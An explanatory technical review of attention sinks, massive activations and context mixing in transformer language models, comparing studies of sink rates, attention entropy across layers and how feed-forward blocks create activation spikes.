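# Attention sinks, massive activations and how much context the late layers of a transformer mix

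## How attention moves information, and what even spreading would require

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer handles a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Most of its arithmetic works on one token at a time, and only attention moves information from one token's vector into another's.

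A common description of trained transformers is that attention works locally in the early layers and globally in the late ones, where it spreads a state of the whole text evenly over all the tokens. Two regularities in trained language models seem to conflict with this. Many attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, put most of their weight on the first token, or on a full stop or a line break, whatever the text is about. The vectors of these tokens also tend to contain a few numbers thousands of times larger than the rest. How far these regularities conflict with the description depends on which of at least three different claims "spreads evenly" is taken to mean.

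### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the design of the Llama models, which has strongly influenced other open models. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to what is already there:

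$$h_i \;\leftarrow\; h_i + F(\mathrm{norm}(h))_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of token $i$, $F$ is the block, and the normalisation rescales every token's vector to a standard length before the block uses it. Researchers call the running vector $h_i$ the residual stream, a framing that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because blocks only add to this vector, its value at any depth is the starting vector plus the sum of all block outputs so far. Whatever layer 5 adds is still present at layer 30 unless a block in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector of token $i$ into probabilities for token $i+1$.

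The late layers are the second half of the stack (layers 17 to 32 in this model), and the final layers are roughly the last 15 per cent.

An attention block contains many heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's normalised vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of one token, multiplied with the key of another, gives a score for that pair. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

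$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A final matrix combines the outputs of all heads into one vector, which the attention block adds to the residual stream. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. In a standard transformer, context mixing (the movement of information from one token's vector into another's) can therefore happen only in the attention blocks.

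The weight $A_{ij}$ and the value $v_j$ in the second formula are easy to confuse. The weight is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$, and the value is the vector which that weight multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a value close to zero moves almost nothing, but most pictures of attention don't show this because they include only the weights.

### Why the weights must go somewhere

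Softmax makes every weight positive, and each token's weights add up to one. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. If a head's scores for a token are all −10, every available token gets an equal weight, just as it would if the scores were all 0 or all 10. So a head cannot reduce its total attention by giving every token a low score.

Researchers have found heads in trained models that link verbs to their subjects. Such a head has nothing to add at a token that is not a verb, but flat scores would make it write the average of all the value vectors into that token. The head would then mix tokens most evenly where it has the least to contribute. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a head to write nothing under softmax. The values it draws on can cancel each other out, or it can put its weight on a token whose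 value is close to zero.

Trained language models do something that looks like the latter. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, noticed that heads in Llama 2 and other models pile weight on the first few tokens, gave these tokens the name attention sinks, and traced the habit to the rule that weights must add up to one. They also discussed a modified softmax that lifts the rule by putting an extra 1 in the denominator:

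$$\frac{e^{x_j}}{1+\sum_m e^{x_m}}$$

If six tokens all score −5, ordinary softmax gives each a sixth of the weight. The modified version gives them about 4 per cent in total, so the head's output nearly vanishes. Xiao and colleagues point out that the change amounts to adding an extra token whose key and value are all zeros, which provides a built-in place to put unneeded weight. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) later trained models of up to a billion parameters with attention weights that need not add up to one. No sinks appeared, which fits Xiao and colleagues' explanation.

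### Sinks, sink rate and massive activations

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many later tokens, regardless of its meaning. The table shows what one row of attention might look like for the last word of "The ferry left before the storm". The scores are made up, and the weights are computed from them with the softmax formula.

| | The | ferry | left | before | the | storm |
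|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight with a sink | 0.866 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Weight if even | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

A score three or four points above the others is enough to give "The" nearly seven eighths of the weight. A row's entropy, $-\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$, is a common measure of how widely it spreads its weight. It runs from 0, when all the weight is on one token, to $\log i$, when token $i$ spreads it evenly over all the tokens available to it. The row with the sink has an entropy of 0.59, and the even row has an entropy of 1.79.

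The effect of such a row depends on the length of the value vector of "The", even when the attention weights stay the same. If that vector is a tenth as long as the other value vectors, the head's output is at most 0.22 of an ordinary value vector's length. The residual stream hardly changes, so the head is approximately a no-op. If the vector has ordinary length, every token with a row like this one receives nearly the same sizeable addition, and "The" is a broadcast sink.

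Xiao and colleagues found that the position of the first tokens mattered far more than their content. They ran Llama-2-13B on a long book, keeping only the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones in memory, and got a perplexity of 5.40 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better). When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60, and the model still attended heavily to the line breaks.

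Researchers disagree on whether an attention sink must, by definition, carry little information. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, count a token as a sink only if it receives very high attention and carries little information. Fesser and colleagues count any position that draws disproportionate attention from many tokens, and leave its function open. Their definition is better for studying what sinks do, because the survey's definition assumes that a sink has little information to pass on.

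To compare whole models, Gu and colleagues introduced a count that others now call by names like sink rate. For each head $h$ in each layer $l$, they average the weight that token $k$ receives from itself and from all later tokens in a text of $T$ tokens, and then take the share of heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}^{l,h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\big(\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\big)$$

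Gu and colleagues chose $\epsilon = 0.3$ because it is fairly strict and depends little on the length of the text, though they acknowledge that no principle determines the value. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) uses the same threshold for the first position, but averages only over tokens from position 16 on. In a text of 64 tokens, the length Gu and colleagues used, a head that spread its weight evenly would give the first token an average of 0.07, so a head above 0.3 is far from even. Such a head may still place up to 70 per cent of its weight elsewhere. Most heads in widely used open models exceed the threshold. This high sink rate is evidence against even spreading, but does not show that little mixing happens.

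*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a single value in the residual stream a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median of its hidden state, the full set of residual-stream vectors at one layer. In an example from Llama 2 7B, only four of some 40,000 values qualify, with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 against a median of 0.2. The model's massive activations occupy the same two channels for every input, and they belong to the first token and the first full stop or line break. Attention heads also concentrate their weight on these tokens, and normalisation links the two phenomena.

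### What the causal mask rules out

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the ones before it, at all positions at once. The input therefore contains the token each position has to predict, and the design must block access to it. The causal mask does this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero, so the sums in the attention formula stop at $i$.

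The restriction holds at every layer. After the first layer, the vector of token $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The next layer's attention combines vectors that also depend on nothing later than $i$, and the same is true of each layer after that. In an answer of 200 tokens, the vector of token 50 can hold information about the prompt and the first 50 tokens of the answer, but not the remaining 150, and only the last token's vector can draw on the prompt and the whole answer.

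This limits how "global" a response-level state (a property of a whole answer, such as its truth or tone) can be. Token 50 can carry such a state only to the extent that the text up to that point settles it or makes it predictable. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) looks for such predictions by training probes on a model's vectors for the prompt to predict features of the coming answer, such as its length, before the model has produced any of it. Success would mean that the prompt's vectors hold something like a plan, not that information had flowed back from the answer.

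The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always exactly one, and its vector changes only through its own value and the feed-forward blocks. Lee (2025) makes the same point in terms of graphs in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, where every later token can draw on the first, but the first never receives anything from another token. Gu and colleagues note that its vector is in effect the output of a feed-forward network applied to one word embedding. Two texts that begin with the same token therefore have identical first-token vectors at every layer, and many models begin every text with the same start marker. When a head in such a model puts all its weight on that marker, it adds the same vector to the attending token regardless of what the rest of the text contains.

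This isolation appears to be part of what makes the first token a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) makes a later token attend only to itself, so that, like the first token, it receives no information from other tokens through attention. This raised that token's sink rate at positions 8, 16 and 32 in all five models tested. At positions 8 and 32, four of the models reached rates between 0.47 and 0.85, but the fifth reached only 0.09 at position 32.

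None of this applies to transformers without a causal mask, such as BERT (a language model that reads a sentence in both directions at once) and most vision transformers. In those models, the first token can collect information from every other token and pass it on, so findings about their sinks do not carry over to language models like Llama without further evidence.

### Three claims in one phrase

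"Late attention spreads a global state evenly" can mean any of the following.

- (a) Even drawing: each late-layer token draws about equally on all earlier tokens, so that $A_{ij} \approx 1/i$.
- (b) Common summary: late attention gives every token the same summary of the context, so that $o_i \approx c$ for all $i$, with a vector $c$ that depends on the text.
- (c) Readable state: a linear probe, meaning a linear classifier trained on the vectors, can recover some global information from most late-layer tokens, however it got there.

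Some general accounts of the architecture come close to saying that late layers spread attention evenly. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a book-length survey, describes late layers as often having "more diffuse attention patterns, aggregating information from many positions", and reports that later layers often have higher entropy. It gives no measurements for either claim, and "more diffuse than early layers" is a much weaker claim than "even". *Emergent musical properties of a transformer under contrastive self-supervised learning* (2025) goes further. From the attention maps of a 12-layer music model on a four-second sample, it concludes that deeper layers distribute attention more uniformly across all tokens, because vertical lines extend across the whole map in those layers. But a vertical line is a column brighter than its neighbours, which means that one token receives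 extra weight from every position. A uniform map would have no lines, so the paper's description fits attention sinks at least as well as it fits even attention.

The same 2026 survey includes the idea of a common summary. It describes heads where most tokens attend to the first position or to a special token. According to the survey, these positions collect global information, which later layers broadcast to the rest. In a model with a causal mask, the first position cannot do this because it cannot attend to the tokens after it. A full stop halfway through the text could, but only for the text before it. Fesser and colleagues have firmer evidence from vision transformers, which have no causal mask. In the deeper layers of one such model, they found sinks with values of ordinary size that add nearly the same vector to every token.

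*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a result close to (b). It shows that, under certain assumptions, a causal mask makes the context of every token converge exponentially toward the first token as layers accumulate. In that limit, all tokens would share the content of the first token rather than a summary of the text.

Even drawing would bring a common summary with it, up to a point. If every token averages the values of all tokens up to its own position, then neighbouring outputs differ by

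$$o_i - o_{i-1} = \frac{v_i - o_{i-1}}{i}$$

and at token 500 the output moves by only a five-hundredth of the gap between the new value and the old average. Tokens far apart can still differ, since half of what token 500 averages comes after token 250. The reverse inference fails, because a broadcast sink can deliver one message to all tokens while each of them ignores nearly everything else. Nor does a common summary make the tokens alike. Fesser and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens exactly as they were. Over-mixing, where repeated averaging makes tokens hard to tell apart, is a separate matter.

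People who build probes rely on the readable state. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores single tokens with a probe for deception. It shows two texts that are identical except for the persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. If the wording also differed, the probe could be responding to the words themselves, as when it detects anger from the angry words in an answer, which requires no mixing. Because the wording is the same, any difference between the scores of matching tokens must come from information that attention carried from the persona to the later tokens. The layer in which this happened cannot be determined from the scores.

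### How a state can be everywhere without late mixing

A simple construction shows that (c) can hold while (a) and (b) both fail. Let the system prompt of a 32-layer model contain the word "dishonest". In layer 8, one head at every token of the answer puts its weight on that word, whose value contains a component $u$ that marks dishonesty. The head adds $u$ to each answer token's residual stream. From layer 17 on, every head puts nearly all its weight on the first token, whose value is close to zero. Since blocks only add, the vector of answer token $i$ at the end is

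$$h_i^{32} = h_i^{8} + (\text{later feed-forward outputs}) + (\text{later attention outputs})$$

and $h_i^{8}$ already contains $u$. As long as no later block cancels it, a linear probe finds $u$ in every answer token at layer 32. Even drawing fails, because the late weights all sit on one token. The common summary fails as well, because late attention writes next to nothing. The state is readable everywhere all the same, thanks to one head in layer 8 and the residual stream.

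Real models may be less tidy than this. Different tokens could pick up the state in different layers and from different words, and feed-forward blocks could make it easier to read many layers after it arrives. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the general rule that the vector at one position can gain information about the next token, because attention brings it in from other positions, but the full set of vectors never can, because each layer computes its output from the previous one.

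Spreading attention evenly is a poor way to deliver a specific fact. At token 500, each earlier token gets 1/500 of the weight, so a single decisive word such as "not" nearly disappears in the average, but a property that hundreds of tokens share, such as the language of the text, remains. A head conveys a single word far better by putting most of its weight on that token.

Under a rival account of depth, we would expect something like the construction. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that early layers encode local and syntactic features, middle layers integrate context and retrieve from it, and later layers refine the result for prediction. The paper does not test this account, since its own experiments examine how much attention fine-tuned models give to supplied documents.

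## Attention maps: where the weight goes at each depth

An attention map is the grid of weights $A_{ij}$ that one head produces for one text, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. These maps are the most direct evidence on even drawing, the claim that late-layer tokens draw about equally on everything before them. If the claim were true, the weights within each late-layer row would be nearly equal.

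### From separator tokens to attention sinks

Researchers noticed heavy attention to apparently meaningless tokens years before the pattern had a name. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues recorded the attention maps of all 144 heads in BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. BERT's input has a start token before the text and a separator token after each of its two paragraphs. In layers 6 to 10 of 12, more than half of all attention went to the two separators, which would have received about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly over 128 tokens. Heads in earlier layers attended heavily to the start token, and those in deeper layers to full stops and commas.

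Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and words that were not nouns, for which this head has no function, mostly attended to the separator. They also measured how strongly BERT's training loss reacts to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the loss reacted very little to changes in the weight on the separator, which supports their suggestion, at least for small changes. Another of their findings counts against the explanation that the separator gathers a summary of its paragraph for other tokens to read. If it did, its own attention should be spread broadly, but it gave over 90 per cent of its weight to itself and the other separator.

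BERT's broadest heads were in its lowest layers, where some put at most a tenth of their weight on any one word. A notable exception was the start token in the last layer, whose attention had an average entropy of 3.89, equal to an even spread over 49 tokens. BERT's training uses this token's final vector to judge whether two passages belong together, so it makes sense for the token to collect information from everywhere. This broad attention gathers a text into one token, which is the reverse of spreading a state over all tokens.

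Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 when it broke a method for saving memory. A model that generates text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the obvious way to limit the cache is to evict the oldest entries. When the first four tokens were evicted, Llama-2-13B's perplexity on the long book mentioned earlier rose from 5.40 to 5,158. Eviction can do so much damage because softmax weights must add up to one. In the ferry example above, "The" has a weight of 0.866. Without it, the weights of the other five words each become about 7.5 times larger, and the head writes a strong mixture of words that had received little weight. The damage varied a good deal between models, and Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90.

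### How many heads are sinks

The largest models in these surveys are from the Llama 3.1 family. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran 170 prompts through three sizes of Llama 3.1 and counted a head as a strong sink if its average attention weight on the start marker exceeded 0.8. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

| Llama 3.1 model | Layers | Heads | Share of strong sinks | Heads that are not strong sinks |
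|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% | about 550 |
| 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% | about 1,360 |
| 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% | about 3,500 |

The share of strong sinks grows with model size, but so does the number of heads below the threshold. The 405B model has more than six times as many of these heads as the 8B model.

Barbero and colleagues also report that in a typical prompt, almost 80 per cent of the 405B model's attention goes to the start marker. This is a share of weight in one prompt, whereas the 78 per cent is a share of heads over many prompts. Neither figure can be derived from the other. If 78 per cent of heads exceed 0.8, the average weight on the marker could be anywhere from 63 to 96 per cent, depending on the exact weights in those heads and the remaining ones.

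Counts of sink heads from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different criteria. Gu and colleagues, using a threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens, counted 99 per cent of heads in Llama 3 8B as sinks, 92 per cent in Llama 2 7B and 77 per cent in GPT2-XL. The survey by Su and colleagues cites 98 per cent for Llama and other widely used models, but this is the share of heads in which the first token receives more weight than any other token. A head could meet that criterion with a weight of only 0.1 on the first token. Gu and colleagues also found that the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, and that it falls more at stricter thresholds.

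The 99 per cent for Llama 3 8B and the 46 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B are therefore compatible. Probably about half the heads in models of this kind give the first token between 30 and 80 per cent of their weight, leaving 20 to 70 per cent for other tokens. The sink persists in longer texts. Xiao and colleagues looked at the 4,096th token of long texts in Llama-2-7B and found that it often gave the first token over half its attention in every layer except the bottom two, compared with 0.02 per cent if attention were spread evenly.

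### Three phases from bottom to top

A count for the whole model does not show where in the stack the sinks are. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, computed the sink rate for each layer separately, with a threshold of 0.3, in six models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The texts were 7,500 school-level maths problems. They divide the stack into three phases:

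- In roughly the first 20 per cent of layers, attention is diffuse and tokens mix broadly.
- From 20 to 85 per cent, most heads put their weight on the first token, and mixing nearly stops.
- In the last 15 per cent, many heads switch to sharp positional patterns, in which each token attends to itself or to the one just before it.

If this is right, attention is broadest in the first layers, the reverse of the common description. The late layers would be a long stretch where heads attend mostly to sinks, followed by a short stretch where they attend mostly to tokens very close by.

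To measure the breadth of attention, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues define a mixing score, which averages the row entropy $H$ introduced earlier over all the rows of a head:

$$\text{mixing score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(A_{i,:})$$

The score, averaged over a layer's heads, starts at 0.7 or more and drops abruptly to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues treat 0.7 as broad mixing, so they presumably scaled the scores to give 1 to a head that spreads its attention perfectly evenly. The formula as written would give that head 3.64 on a text of 100 tokens, and a score of 0.7 would mean attention no broader than an even split between two tokens.

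Entropy does not depend on where the weight goes. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) includes it among its measures because it detects sinks that move away from the first token. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish one kind of concentration from another. The next table shows this for four idealised heads on a text of 100 tokens, using the unscaled formula.

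| Each token attends to | Mixing score | Average weight on first token |
|---|---|---|
| all tokens so far, evenly | 3.64 | 0.05 |
| the first token only | 0 | 1.00 |
| the previous token only | 0 | 0.02 |
| itself only | 0 | 0.01 |

A low score is good evidence that a head doesn't attend evenly across tokens, but it doesn't show that the head is idle, because a head that copies information from the previous token into each token also scores zero. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge this and use the weight on the first token and on the attending token itself to tell sinks from local heads.

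They also report that attention broadens again in the final layers only in models without rotary position encoding. This encoding, which most recent open models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that attention scores reflect the distance between two tokens. It makes sharp positional heads easier to build. The evidence for this difference between models is thin because only one of the six, Bloom 1.7B, lacks rotary encoding.

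A model without rotary encoding can end with broad attention, but it need not. Two older models, GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B, add a learned vector for each position to the token vectors instead of rotating queries and keys. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports their attention entropy layer by layer. GPT-2 ends with broad attention, with an entropy of 2.32 in layer 12, equivalent to an even spread over ten tokens. OPT-1.3B's entropy falls steadily from 3.91 in layer 1, equivalent to 50 tokens, to 0.79 in layer 23, equivalent to two.

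The borders between the phases are also less regular than the percentages suggest. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues say that the first phase lasts only one layer in some models. Llama 3 8B seems close to this, at least on short texts. If 99 per cent of its 1,024 heads are sinks, only about ten fall below the threshold, which is about a third of the heads in one layer. Sinks can also remain strong in the last layer. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, shows a head in layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct that is a strong sink and one in layer 1 that is a weak sink.

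### The clash over the middle layers

Barbero and colleagues describe the middle layers of Llama 3.1 as "much more active" than the rest, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that sinks nearly stop mixing in these layers. Barbero, Arroyo and Michael Bronstein co-wrote both papers, so the conflict is unlikely to come from two groups with different theories. The papers' set-ups differ in several ways.

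| | Barbero and colleagues | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B | Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B, Bloom 1.7B |
| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Texts | 170 prompts | 7,500 maths problems |
| Middle layers | more active | mostly sinks |

The choice of texts probably explains little. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated their measurements on 5,000 examples each of code, web prose and harder mathematics, and got very similar curves. Differences between models could explain more, but Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related. Llama 3 70B and two other very large models also had sinks in the middle layers when tested on a single maths problem.

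The remaining difference, the threshold, could explain the whole conflict. Suppose that every head in a middle layer gives the first token 60 per cent of its weight on average, and every head in a later layer gives it 90 per cent. At a threshold of 0.3, every head in both layers counts as a sink. At 0.8, only the heads in the later layer do, so the middle layer looks fully active. Both papers would then be right. Plotting one model at both thresholds on the same prompts would be a simple test.

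Entropy measurements, which need no threshold, support the same conclusion. In LLaMA-1B, *Attention Degradation* reports an entropy of 0.91 in layer 3, a peak of 2.25 in layer 8, and 1.02 in layer 14. These values correspond to attention spread evenly over two or three tokens, then nine or ten, then about three. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) reports a related pattern in three open models across 11 tasks. Entropy drops sharply in the shallow layers, rises gradually and falls again in the middle layers, then rises again in the deep layers before a final decline.

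A bump of this size also fits the low scores that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report. For a row of 1,000 tokens, an entropy of 2.25 is about a third of the maximum. This is close to the 0.3 to 0.4 they report after the early layers, if their scores are scaled as suggested above. So the middle layers of Llama models probably spread attention somewhat more broadly than the layers on either side, while still giving the first token a large part of the weight.

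Neither paper finds evenly spread attention in the late layers, where the common description places it, so their disagreement matters less for this question than it first appears. If Barbero and colleagues are right that the middle layers are the active ones, the layers above them are less active and so even further from that description. The renewed rise in entropy in *Sparse Growing Transformer* is the best evidence here that attention broadens somewhat late in the stack. But attention can still be far from even when entropy rises from a low level, and in all three models entropy falls again before the end.

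### How sinks vary with the text

Gu and colleagues found negligible differences in the sink rate across 17 kinds of text from a standard training collection. When they used random tokens instead, 91 per cent of heads in Llama 3 8B were still above the threshold. Random tokens lowered the rate most in Mistral-7B, from 97 to 75 per cent.

A text that repeats a single token has a much larger effect. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, the sink rate on such texts was zero. This is because identical tokens have identical value vectors, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Attention therefore adds the same vector at every position, and the tokens remain identical at every layer, so the first token cannot receive more weight than its copies. GPT-2 adds position information to the token vectors themselves, which keeps the copies distinct, and GPT2-XL still had a sink rate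 of 62 per cent.

*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in attention maps. On repeated tokens, Llama 2 and Bloom lost their sinks, and their attention became roughly uniform apart from a decline with distance. GPT-2 kept its sink, as did GPT-OSS, whose softmax has an extra learned term. Trained language models can therefore come close to attending evenly across tokens, but in this case every token holds the same information, so mixing has no effect.

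Across ordinary texts, sink strength varies mostly in the middle and last layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 20,000 passages of educational web text through three models and compared the passages with the strongest and weakest sinks. The breadth of attention hardly differed between the two groups in the early layers, but in the deeper layers some heads were idle on one passage and active on another.

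Researchers disagree on whether the layer where sinks first appear also depends on the text. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps at about layer 2, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) treats this as a fixed property of the model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report a fixed layer for each of their models, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M. But *Before Attention Sinks Form* found a counterexample in Qwen3. It defines the start of the sink as the first layer in which at least half the heads exceed 0.3, and the sink started at layer 3 for 10 of its 50 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40. In all of these models, the sinks appear long before the late layers.

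Most of these counts cover only the first token, so they miss the sinks on full stops and line breaks. According to Su and colleagues, words with little meaning of their own can become sinks too. Fu and colleagues found the sinks on punctuation and other special tokens instead of the first token in Transformer-XL, an older model that processes text in blocks and carries some memory from one block to the next. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a head in Pythia 410M that concentrates on a token other than the first. They measured how unevenly the columns of its map receive weight, which can reveal a sink at any position.

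Weight on a delimiter is harder to interpret than weight on the first token, because a full stop can hold information about the text before it, and a head that attends to it could be retrieving a summary. Clark and colleagues argue against this idea based on where BERT's separator token attends, but their argument does not necessarily apply to full stops in models with a causal mask.

### What a map leaves out

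Attention maps leave out the value vectors, which are often short for the first token, so the weight on a token does not measure how much information moves from it. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of early work on BERT, notes that the special tokens' share shrinks once vector lengths are taken into account.

Averaging can also hide what a head does. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the start marker almost all the time, but attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Suppose such a head attends to an apostrophe on 5 tokens in a text of 100 and to the start marker on the other 95. Its average weight on the start marker is about 0.95, so it counts as a strong sink even at the strictest threshold used above, although it responds to every apostrophe. Llama 3.1 405B has 3,500 or so heads that are not strong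 sinks, and the 78 per cent that are may include many heads like this one.

Averaging over heads can also make attention look more even than it is. If ten heads each put all their weight on a different one of the ten preceding tokens, their average is spread evenly over all ten. An even map averaged over a layer is therefore weak evidence that any single head mixes information from many tokens.

Averages by distance have a similar flaw. When *Attention Degradation* measured how attention weakens with distance, LLaMA-1B appeared to attend far more to tokens 100 places back than to tokens 5 places back. This was because the study's sampling made the token 100 places back the first in the sequence. A reader who didn't know this could mistake the result for strong long-range mixing.

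Finally, a column in a late layer's attention map stands for a position, and by then the vector at that position holds more than the original word. Suppose an early head has copied a character's name from page one into the vector of a comma on page three. A late head that attends only to this comma, one place back, can then bring in the name, though its map would look purely local. The sharp positional heads that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find in the final layers could therefore be passing on information from far away, and we cannot tell from their maps alone how often this happens.

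## Hidden states: how massive activations produce sinks

Attention maps show which tokens become sinks. The hidden states of these tokens largely explain why heads at so many depths favour the same ones. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that attention in several language models concentrates on the tokens with massive activations. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had noticed values of up to 3,000 in a few channels and an unusually long vector at the first token, but Sun's group named the phenomenon and linked it to sinks.

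Sun and colleagues ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each through several models and recorded the largest values after every layer. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly the same size until layer 30 of 32. The largest one averages 2,557 across the texts, with a standard deviation of only 141, whereas the standard deviation of ordinary values exceeds their average. When they replaced the massive activations with their averages, making them identical for every text, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles stayed at 5.47. Setting them to zero ruined the model. The model therefore needs the massive activations, but their exact sizes carry almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues compare them to bias terms, which are constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

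### How a feed-forward block makes the spike

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Shangwen Sun and colleagues (a different group), traces the process step by step. It calls a token with massive activations a spike token and the affected channels spike channels. The spike comes from a feed-forward block near the bottom of the stack. In Llama models, such a block computes two sets of numbers from a token's normalised vector $\tilde h$, multiplies them pairwise, and maps the products back to the residual stream:

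$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big)$$

The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If it changes little for a given token, each output channel is approximately a sum of products of two linear functions of $\tilde h$. In the spike channels of Llama 2 7B, a single direction $s$ dominates this sum, so that for spike channel $k$

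$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

Doubling a token's alignment with $s$ quadruples the output. The gain $\lambda_k$ is very large in a few channels, and these channels share almost the same $s$, so they spike together in proportions set by their gains. Most token vectors have only a small component along $s$ and produce no spike.

The spike stays in the residual stream after the block adds it. Later blocks typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the spike channels, until one or a few blocks near the top add values of about the same size as the spike but with the opposite sign. The next table lists the layers where this happens, converted from the block numbers that Shangwen Sun and colleagues report.

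| Model | Layers | Spike added in | Spike cancelled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Llama 3 8B cancels its spike only in the last feed-forward block, after the last attention block. Of the other six models, Qwen2.5 14B has three attention blocks after the first block that cancels the spike, and the rest have at most one. Nearly all late-layer attention in these models therefore happens while the spike is at full size.

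### Why first tokens and delimiters trigger it

The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to its vector in every text. In trained models, these maps turn the vector toward $s$, almost regardless of which token it is. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this by putting each token from a model's vocabulary in the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced a spike, and at least 98 per cent did in each of the seven models. Most of the tokens that didn't were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random starting values, probably because the model seldom saw them in training. Tokens that spiked in the first position rarely did so in later ones.

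In many early-layer heads, a full stop attends mostly to itself, even though it can attend to the words before it. This is because its embedding happens to line up with the learned scaling factors of the normalisation step, which makes its normalised vector unusually large. Attending to itself isolates the full stop much as the causal mask isolates the first token, and the same linear maps carry it toward $s$. This explanation fits the finding in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* that forcing a later token to attend only to itself raises its sink rate.

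Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that models differ in which tokens spike. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, only the first token does. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or line break also spikes. In Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, so do other delimiters and words such as "and" and "of". Full stops may spike because they attend to themselves, but that would not explain why only the first one spikes in Llama 2 7B.

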